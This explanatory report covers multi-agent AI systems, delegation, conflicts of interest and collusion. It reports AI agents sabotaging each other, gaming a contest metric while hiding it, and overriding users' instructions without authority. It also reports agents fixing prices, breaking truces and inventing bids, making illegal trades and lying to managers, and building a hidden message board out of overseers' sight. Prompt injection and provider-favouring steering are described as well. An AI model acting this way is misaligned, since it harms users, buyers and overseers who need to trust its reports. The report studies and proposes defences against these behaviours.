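One alternative is to approve a range of actions in advance. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on NIST guidance from August 2026, calls this a "flight plan". The agent can work without interruption as long as it stays within the plan.

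### Relying on agents too much or too little

Approving a plan in advance helps only if people can recognise a bad one. In a 2025 experiment by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 248 people used a language-model agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent worked well when its plan was good and the person stepped in where necessary, but people easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible.

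Using an AI system doesn't necessarily correct such misjudgements. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, mainly ones running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards, they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much an AI system helps them, as the participants in Anthropic's market did.

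People can also rely on AI too little. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

Anthropic's usage data from 2026 show that experienced users let agents act without step-by-step approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users could be sensibly shifting from checking every step to watching for trouble, although the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

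### The agent's estimate of the person

Before asking for approval, an agent should consider how much the answer will be worth. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) studies how agents can estimate people's trustworthiness. The relevant qualities depend on the task. If success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be all that matters. The person must also be willing to do the task, which depends on how its rewards compare with the time and effort involved.

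The 10% and 90% in the example of the 40 purchases are estimates of this kind. If a principal approves every request within two seconds, the agent has little reason to treat the next approval as a real check. It could group minor questions together, or replace "Approve?" with a choice between two locks. But it must not skip an approval that the mandate requires just because it expects the principal to be careless, since that would expand its own authority.

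Agents can also ask people directly about their abilities and willingness. In one of Centeio Jorge's studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their willingness only in non-critical situations, because efficiency mattered most in urgent or high-stakes work. She warns that machines that judge people's trustworthiness could harm them or undermine their autonomy.

### What agents can learn from lawyers

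Lawyers also negotiate for clients and have to decide when to consult them. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was preparing negotiation standards for its agents and consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. According to a summary by the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic wanted to know when an agent should return to its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of the other side's AI without becoming paranoid. It had also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

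Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, the client decides whether to accept a settlement, but can authorise the lawyer in advance to accept one. A lawyer may not lie to the other side about material facts, but doesn't have to reveal the lowest offer the client would take. By this standard, the bicycle seller's agent could keep quiet about the repair shop's $30 offer, but could not claim that worn tyres were new.

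The rules for delegation closely parallel the law of agency, which covers everyone who acts for someone else. French law has regulated mandates since 1804, and according to Clubic, an agent may do only what the mandate allows. In common-law countries such as the US, an agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a sub-agent. Many agents also have a fiduciary duty to put the principal's interests ahead of their own.

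However, a limit that the principal keeps secret may not protect them. If the buyer's conduct gives the seller good reason to believe that the agent is allowed to spend $100, the buyer may have to pay even if the agent's real limit was $60. Lawyers call this apparent authority. This rule gives principals a reason to let sellers check mandates, despite the risk of revealing too much.

The comparison is limited because an AI agent is not a legal person. It can't pay damages or lose its licence, so a person or company has to be responsible. In 2024 Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's incorrect information because the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The argument failed, as IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* recounts. US law already recognises contracts made by electronic agents, though that recognition doesn't settle what loyalty an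 agent owes its user. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that no legal framework existed for AI agents that trade on people's behalf is therefore somewhat too strong.

An agent's loyalty is also harder to verify than its authority, because a valid mandate shows what a user has allowed the agent to do, but not whether the agent puts that user's interests ahead of its provider's. A lawyer normally can't represent both sides in a negotiation, yet the same company's model represented both the buyer and the seller of the bicycle.

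## Modelling threats from conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest between agents are often hard to see, because the party that gains may be a platform or a model's provider that takes no visible part in the conversation. A threat model helps find these conflicts before they cause harm.

### How to build a threat model

1. List everyone who can affect the outcome, including the companies that supply the models and run the platform.
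2. Write down what each party gains, and from what.
3. Write down what each party knows that the others don't.
4. List what each party can do, such as send messages, pay or rank listings.
5. Work out which deviation would pay, given the answers so far. A deviation is any way of breaking the rules or failing someone the party works for. Also consider what each party could do if it were broken or hijacked, whether or not it would gain.
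6. Ask who would notice, how soon and with what evidence.
7. Choose a safeguard that changes the result, then go back to step 5, because a safeguard often just moves the problem. A seller who expects someone to inspect the tyres may hide worn brakes instead.

Suppose the bicycle sale takes place between strangers, on a platform that charges 5% of the price. The company behind the buyer's agent earns a commission on some listings. The details are invented:

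| Party | Gains from | Knows privately | Can do | Deviation that pays | Who would notice | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | A low price | Would pay up to $80 | Pay, complain, ask for a refund | Invent damage to get a partial refund | The seller, who can't prove it | Photos at handover |
| Seller | A high price | The tyres are worn | Describe the bicycle | Call the tyres new | The buyer, after delivery | Random inspections and a deposit |
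| Buyer's agent | Commission for its provider | The buyer's needs and limit | Choose which listings the buyer sees | Leave out cheaper listings | Probably nobody | An agent from another company repeats the search |
| Seller's agent | A high score for completed sales | The seller would take $30 | Accept offers | Take a low offer early | The seller, if the log shows other offers | Score the agent on price too |
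| Platform | 5% of each price | Both sides' limits | Pass on messages, rank listings | Hint at the buyer's limit to the seller's agent | Neither side | Keep the limits off the platform |

The platform's row is easy to overlook because its gain on each sale is small, but the size of a party's gain is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. If a hint raised the price from $65 to $79, the platform would earn 70 cents more and the buyer would lose $14. Over a million such sales, the platform would earn an extra $700,000.

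Who can put a safeguard in place depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An employer that runs an internal market can change the score of the seller's agent. On a shared platform, the platform's rules would have to require that change, and on the open internet the buyer can only take their own precautions.

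### When breaking a rule pays

If a party cares only about its own gain, a deviation pays when

*g* > *q* × *P*

where *g* is the gain, *q* is the probability of detection and *P* is the penalty. Suppose that calling worn tyres new adds $20 to the price and the penalty is $150. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $15, so the lie pays by $5 on average. At 20%, the expected penalty is $30 and the lie loses $10. The break-even point is 20/150, or about 13%. If the seller also has to return the $20 when caught, it falls to 20/170, or about 12%.

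The platform could also keep detection at 10% and deter the lie by raising the penalty above $200. A higher penalty may cost less than more inspections, but it hurts honest sellers when inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly penalise 2% of honest sellers, a $150 penalty costs each honest seller $3 per sale on average. A $1,500 penalty would cost them $30 per sale, nearly half the price of the bicycle, and many sellers would be unable to pay a penalty that large.

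Inspections also cost money. If each one costs $10 and always exposes a lie, inspecting a fifth of all sales costs $2 per sale. If one seller in five would otherwise lie, this is worth it, because it saves buyers an average of $4 per sale. If only one in twenty would lie, it saves them $1, less than the inspections cost. Drawing on the economist Gary Becker's analysis of crime, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička argue more generally in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* that the cost of preventing misconduct is part of the cost of misconduct, and that heavy checks can make a system less efficient.

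### Selfish and broken agents need different defences

The Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model describes systems in which some members are selfish and others are broken or malicious. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues developed it in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005) for computers that have different owners and store backups of one another's files. Altruistic computers follow the protocol even when breaking it would benefit them. Rational ones break it only if they gain overall. Byzantine ones may do anything, even if it harms them.

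If designers treat every deviation as Byzantine, the usual defence is to keep enough honest members to outweigh the faulty ones, which works only if the number of faulty members is limited. The protocol that Aiyer and colleagues designed tolerates at most (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine members out of *n*, which is 16 for one of its intended groups, a set of 50 non-profit organisations. But all 50 could save disk space by quietly deleting other members' files. If 17 did so and the designers had relied on outweighing them, the guarantee would fail, even though none of the 17 was faulty or malicious and a penalty could have kept them all honest.

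Designers who treat every member as rational may rely on a penalty that makes deletion unprofitable. A computer with a failing disk will still lose files, and a vandal who doesn't mind the penalty will still delete them. If the system keeps no spare copies, a single such member can cause data loss.

Aiyer and colleagues combined penalties for rational members with protection against a limited number of Byzantine ones. When a computer agrees to store a file, it signs a promise that contains the file's digital fingerprint. If it later returns the wrong data in a signed message, the two messages prove that it broke the promise. Silence is harder to punish, since a third party can't tell whether the computer failed to answer or the accuser is lying. The protocol lets members refuse service to a computer that doesn't send an expected message, and give extra work to one that answers late. It also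 makes evasive answers take as much effort as useful ones.

These defences needed a trusted authority to decide who could join, so that offenders couldn't return under new names. They also assumed that rational members don't collude. Colluders counted as Byzantine, so a large cartel would exceed the number of Byzantine members the defences could tolerate.

A language model trained to be honest resembles an altruistic member, since it may mention the worn tyres even though hiding them would be more profitable. The protocol didn't depend on altruistic members, and a market shouldn't depend on honest models either, because the next seller may use a different model.

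Rehák and colleagues also distinguish competing from doing harm. A seller who undercuts a rival takes a sale from the rival, but the group's total benefit stays the same or rises. Rehák and colleagues call an action adversarial if it does the group a lot of harm and brings the agent little or nothing. For example, an agent might send 1,000 enquiries to save its user $1, while the sellers spend $200 answering them. If the agent is rational and payments are possible, the sellers could offer a $2 discount to anyone who sends only one enquiry. An agent that floods them with enquiries for no gain wouldn't respond to the discount, so the sellers would have to block it.

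### When an agent serves its provider

The buyer's agent in the table could earn its provider a commission by leaving out cheaper listings. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models favour their provider in this kind of conflict. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant, with standing instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models also inferred how rich the user was, and on average they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to apparently wealthy users and 49% of the time to poorer ones.

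The rates varied so much between models that the instructions alone can't explain the result. Some outcomes are also much worse than booking an expensive flight. When a user needed money and the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. A table helps because it shows both prices to the user and the model, but only if it includes the better option. It is also unlikely to protect someone in financial trouble who isn't comparing products. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to such users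 in all 200 trials. Most of the models tested were small or old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

People rarely notice when a chatbot steers them towards sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

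| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book |
| --- | --- |
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, they weren't necessarily worse, so the experiment measures how far chatbots can steer people more than how much the steering harms them.

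When the chatbot hid its aim, only 15% of participants reported any bias. If half of those who did complained to a regulator, the chance of detection would be about 7%. A $150 penalty would then cost the provider about $11 on average, too little to outweigh a $20 gain. Regulators that want to deter steering therefore need to run tests themselves rather than wait for complaints.

Such tests have to examine the assistant's questions as well as its final recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a platform can steer a shopper by choosing which questions to ask. For example, if the sponsored bicycle is the lightest, the assistant asks how much weight matters and never mentions brakes. The shopper answers truthfully, and a recommender that knows nothing about the sponsorship picks the sponsored bicycle. The study used simulated shoppers, so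 it shows how this could work but not how often it happens. Testers should also use the same chatbots that consumers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most earlier research on shopping recommendations relied on programming interfaces and on questions written by researchers.

A model may favour its provider even if nobody tells it to. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as cloud storage, for which several companies offered comparable products. They measured bias as the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model chose services from its own provider or a closely linked company and how often three unaffiliated models chose the same services. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias, of up to 18.8 points. When models worked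 as agents and built whole projects, the bias reached 39.2 points. Agents that chose the affiliated company's services early also tended to use them in unrelated parts of the project, in up to 90.3% of cases. The bias might come from the training data rather than a commercial plan, but the user still ends up tied to one supplier.

Other evidence of self-favouring is weaker. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own companies' products only 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but these word-association tests don't show what a model would do with a user's money.

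### Conflicts between users

The buyer and the seller want different prices, and each can try to use the other's agent to get a better one. People often tell a shopping agent about their tastes and circumstances in ordinary language. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can use these descriptions to infer how much a buyer would pay. If an agent mentions that its principal is a surgeon who needs a bicycle by Monday, it may reveal its principal's $80 limit without stating it. The agent should tell sellers only what they need to know, such as the frame size and the delivery date.

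Users can also come into conflict through an agent they share. If two colleagues ask the office assistant for the same meeting room, an agent that simply tries to please may give it to whoever asks last or most insistently. Each colleague then gains by pressing harder. The organisation can avoid this with a rule that the first booking stands unless a named manager changes it.

### Worker agents that compete for credit

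Agents in one team may work against each other if their scores depend on who did what. Suppose a task earns a team of three agents 30 points but uses 15 points' worth of one agent's computing budget. If they split the reward equally, the agent that does the task gets only 10 points, so it is better off leaving the task to others. If that agent gets all 30 points, it has a reason to do the task, but also to claim a teammate's work as its own.

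Anderson warns that developers may train agents with such individual rewards, which would encourage the agents to free-ride, claim credit deceptively or obscure their work so that others can't steal it. Anderson also argues that adding another model to grade the agents wouldn't solve the problem, because agents that still gained from the behaviour would learn to do it more subtly. A log that records each agent's changes as they happen would make false claims easier to detect. But the log wouldn't reward an agent for helping a teammate, so part of the score should still depend on the team's result.

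### Saboteurs and planted instructions

A covert saboteur is a team member that pretends to cooperate while trying to make the work fail. The deterrence condition is of little use here because the saboteur's gain may be unknown or may lie outside the system. Modellers should instead estimate how much damage any one member could do before others noticed. A team can reduce that damage by having a different member check each important result against independent evidence, and by not letting anyone approve their own work.

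It is hard for an agent to notice that a source is lying, even when the evidence is available. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports, but nobody had told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Trust scores, which track how reliable each source has been, are one way to help weaker models notice unreliable sources.

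In prompt injection, an outsider makes an agent work against its user by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a product listing. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the outside text together and may mistake the outside text for part of the request. According to Stewart Gloster and colleagues, prompt injection is especially dangerous when the agent has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

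The outsider may be anonymous, so the chance of a penalty is close to zero. The safeguard therefore has to limit what a deceived agent can do, by removing at least one of the three conditions. In the bicycle example, one agent could read the listings without access to the buyer's limit or to payments. It would pass on only the price, frame size and condition, in fixed fields, to a second agent that deals with the buyer.

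Using several agents doesn't in itself make a system safer. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the multi-agent designs it tested, mainly with GPT-4o, were easier to misuse than a single agent. Restricting an agent's access doesn't stop outsiders from influencing its advice either. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how a company can plant content that steers a personal agent towards the company's aims, without gaining new permissions, changing facts about the products or knowing anything about the user. In some conversations the influence lasted until the user authorised the final action. A second search by an agent that hasn't read the planted content could reveal how that content changed the advice.

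### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's experiment of August 2026, three copies of one Claude model had orders to rewrite the same Python program in different languages. Sabotage arose without an attacker or a selfish agent. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

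With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting their own work. Rehák and colleagues call this kind of harm unintentionally adversarial, and list limited knowledge and a lack of shared norms among its causes. They also warn that agents may disagree about who caused a loss. An administrator who saw only the sabotage might conclude that the agents were Byzantine and replace them, but new copies given the same orders would probably fight too.

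Anthropic sorted the runs that settled into three kinds of ending: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one refused to go on; and truce, where all three agreed to stop or found some other solution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle, which Anthropic attributes to the models' failure to consider the other agents' goals. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

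Mythos 5 had a 98% truce rate, but it didn't always behave peacefully. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. More capable models could also take forceful action faster. A post on the forum LessWrong about the Anthropic experiment points out that it's unclear whether the truces emerged on their own or because the company had trained the model to cooperate. If training caused them, other developers' models may not behave this way.

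In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the language with the fastest program would win. The agent using Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and handed the program over, which meant dropping their users' instructions.

The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had no authority to hold it. A user who asked for a Go program might have had good reasons, such as a team that knew only Go, and the agents didn't check. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and called for a human to intervene. That takes longer, but it lets the people who gave the conflicting orders choose the language.

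## Collusion between agents

The Mythos 5 agents that settled their fight with a speed contest were cooperating, and the contest was better than sabotage. But members of a price cartel also cooperate to avoid a costly price war. To tell useful cooperation from collusion, it helps to ask whom the agreement harms and whether the rules protect them.

Suppose three shops sell the same bicycle lights through agents. If the agents arrange to share a delivery van, nobody loses. If they warn one another about a customer who files false refund claims, that customer loses, but had no right to the refunds. If they agree never to sell below $20, buyers pay more, and competition law is meant to protect buyers from such agreements. In a team of agents with a single principal, the principal needs the protection. Two agents that secretly pass the hard jobs to their teammates may both get better scores while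 the team's work suffers.

Some cases remain unclear, such as the speed contest, which ended the sabotage at the expense of the two users whose agents lost.

### Why a cartel can last

A cartel member can always earn more today by undercutting the others, so a cartel lasts only if the future losses outweigh that gain. Suppose *n* sellers have identical products and costs, and buyers always choose the lowest price. At the cartel's price, the sellers together earn a profit of *M* per round, or *M*/*n* each. A seller who charges a cent less takes almost all of *M* for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no seller makes a profit again.

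The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. It is lower when interest rates are high or the market may soon close. Staying in the cartel is worth

*M*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − *δ*))

and undercutting is worth *M*. The cartel therefore holds when

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold for *δ* is 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight. Suppose the market earns $240 per round and *δ* is 0.8. With three sellers, each gets $80 per round, so staying in the cartel is worth $400, more than the $240 from undercutting. With eight, each gets $30 per round, so staying is worth $150 and the cartel collapses. If *δ* is 0.9, staying is worth $800 to each of three sellers and $300 to each of eight, so both cartels hold.

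Agents can change prices very often, which pushes *δ* towards 1. With daily pricing and 5% annual interest, *δ* is about 0.9999, high enough to sustain a cartel of thousands of sellers. In practice, large groups have trouble agreeing on a price and noticing who undercut it. If the others take *k* rounds to notice, the undercutter has the market to itself for those *k* rounds, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. At *δ* = 0.9, the three-seller cartel survives a delay of three rounds but not four, and the eight-seller cartel doesn't survive a delay of two.

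A cartel can last when this condition holds, but it won't necessarily form, because selling at cost is also stable in the same game. Knowing which round is last undermines a cartel. No seller has a reason to keep its price high in that round, so perfectly rational sellers wouldn't do so in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

### Price-fixing in simulated markets

In its August 2026 pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

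Using only a public listings board, with no direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, in a fully competitive market. If the matched prices stay well above cost, buyers lose as much as they would from an explicit agreement. Competition law generally targets agreements, though, so sellers that only watch and copy one another may not be breaking the law.

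Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, runs for longer and gives agents more freedom. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The new model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. In the single-player version, its final balance was $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

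Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and that the testers found no deception or power-seeking. This partly contradicts Anderson, who writes that both the lies and the cartels disappeared when the training was removed. Anthropic's explanation mentions dishonesty but not cartels. The training therefore seems to explain the lying better than it explains the price-fixing, which may need no cause beyond an order to make money.

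Later Claude models also colluded. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Agents also break collusive agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke truces and invented bids from suppliers. A seller gains most from a minimum price when only its rivals follow it, so it may propose one that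 it doesn't intend to keep.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. This is consistent with the Arena results, since a model can do well when examined on its own and still fix prices with rivals. But the Arena puts models under unusual pressure. For Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company. The results show that current models will fix prices under such pressure, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary shop's pricing agent would.

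### Collusion within a team

Agents on the same team have less reason to collude because they share a goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a secret channel would lead them to collude anyway. Teams divided up software jobs, arranged hospital transfers or scheduled meetings. The agents discussed the task, then each chose an action, and the team's score was the sum of its members' scores. In some runs, two of the agents also had a secret channel.

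To detect collusion in what agents did, the experimenters calculated each agent's regret, which is how many points it lost by not choosing its best action, given everyone else's choices. If the pair's regret averages 2 points and the other agents' averages 6, the pair has an advantage of 4. GPT-5.4 also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. Both measures were compared with runs that had only a public channel:

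| Models out of 19 that showed | No instruction to collude | Instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A larger advantage for the pair | 11 | 15 |
| A collusion rating at least 1 point higher | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting, but a rise in advantage for 11 of 19 models is weak support for this. If the secret channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about one time in three, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. For example, an agent in a pair not told to collude sent a message claiming a task that suited it and suggesting they avoid duplicate work, which is ordinary teamwork.

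Agents often failed to collude even when instructed to. Some planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Success depended partly on which agents took part. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably got what they wanted, while groups of ordinary departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome. Reading the secret channel and checking agents' claims against independent information both reduced collusion significantly.

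*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between groups and individuals. An agent that managed a firm's investments was given a secret tip about a merger, without being told to use it. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs. When three agents split the work of gathering information, recommending a trade and making the decision, the rate was 68.2%. In 62.2% of all team runs, the final agent then hid the reason from its manager and kept up the lie under questioning, compared with 31.0% of single-agent runs. Among runs with an illegal trade, the rates were about 91% and 88%, so working in a team mainly made the trade more likely and hardly changed how often agents lied about it afterwards.

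General training in honesty, with no examples of insider trading, cut the teams' rate of illegal trades to 37%. All seven models were open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They are much weaker than today's strongest models, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

Agents have also coordinated unprompted outside experiments on collusion. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work independently, but Anderson recounts that they used file names to build a hidden message board, where they shared ways to break in. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations. It believes that training agents to take tasks from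 a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to one another.

### Governance graphs

A governance graph is a public diagram of the states an agent can be in, such as "active" or "suspended", and the permitted moves between them. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated market with two firms and two products. The market used Cournot competition, in which the firms' agents chose how much of each product to make in each round, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't message each other but could see the market's history.

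The gain from collusion can be calculated from the figures in the 2024 experiment that this study builds on. The price of each product is $100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the two firms' combined output of that product. One firm makes the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, prices are about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes only its cheaper product, 60 units of it, prices rise to $70, and each firm earns $1,800, a gain of $356.

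The governance graph works as follows:

1. A monitoring program checks the public results for signs of collusion. These include firms changing output at the same time, firms keeping their output unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and each firm specialising in a different product.
2. If the signs cross fixed thresholds, the program opens a case. A second program looks up which moves the graph allows from the firm's current state, makes one and records it in a permanent log.
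3. The firm moves from active to warning, then to fined, and in the worst case to suspended. A warning costs nothing. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
4. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can also earn credits by competing normally for two rounds, and each credit lowers its fine by one level.

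Every round, the agents receive a notice of their status and how to improve it. The monitoring program uses fixed calculations instead of a language model, so the firms' agents can't persuade it to change a finding. The programs override the agents' decisions only to stop production during a suspension.

As with other rules, the graph deters collusion if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, a 35% fine costs $630, so it deters the firms if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A 100% fine costs $1,800, so a 20% chance is enough.

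Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the graph with no rules and with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs:

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

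The ban made little difference overall, and with GPT-5 Mini the average level of collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban set no consequences for violations. The graph reduced collusion in every combination of models, but this required repeated enforcement. It issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no enforcement.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The collusion level measures market dominance and specialisation, two of the signs that the monitoring program penalises, so agents could lower it by avoiding those signs while still keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16% compared with no rules, but part of that drop came from fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they haven't tested the graph with three or more firms or with agents that can message each other.

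### Remedies from competition policy

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) studied how the tools that authorities use against human cartels could apply to AI agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise these tools as sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. One open problem is that an AI agent has no fixed identity, because its operator can copy, rename or replace it within seconds. A suspension therefore has to apply to the owner and all the owner's agents.

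Leniency lets the first cartel member to confess avoid the penalty, and it works by making members distrust one another. Suppose a seller would earn another $200 by staying in a cartel but would pay a $600 penalty if the cartel were exposed. If the only danger is an audit with a 20% chance of exposing the cartel, the expected penalty is $120, so the seller stays. If the seller fears that another member may confess, and this raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected penalty is $300, so it does better to confess first.

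Copies of the same model may be able to predict one another's choices, which weakens that distrust. If each copy expects the rest to stay silent, none has to rush to confess. An owner with five agents in a cartel could also have one confess to gain immunity while the other four keep colluding. To prevent this, the authority should grant leniency to the owner, on condition that the owner discloses every agent it controls and stops them all from colluding.

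Auditors can look for prices that stay high when costs fall, read agents' messages, or send in a test seller that proposes a cartel and see who agrees. Agents can hide signals in ordinary messages or prices, so a clean transcript doesn't prove that they acted independently. Renaming also makes auditing harder, because it splits one seller's history into several short records that each look harmless. An auditor with access to an agent can run a copy of it through the same market again, but with a rival that cuts its price. If the copy repeatedly punishes the rival and then returns to the old high price, that is much better evidence of collusion than identical prices. Any AI model used in the audit should come from a different family than the agents it checks, since Anderson warns that misbehaviour can be highly correlated across copies of one model.

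Market design can make collusion less profitable or harder to maintain. A platform could show sellers their rivals' prices only after a delay. At *δ* = 0.9, a delay of four rounds would be enough to break the three-seller cartel. But buyers need to see current prices, so a seller can see them too by creating an agent that poses as a buyer. The platform could require each buyer's agent to prove that it represents a real customer, though a seller could still pay a customer to check the prices.

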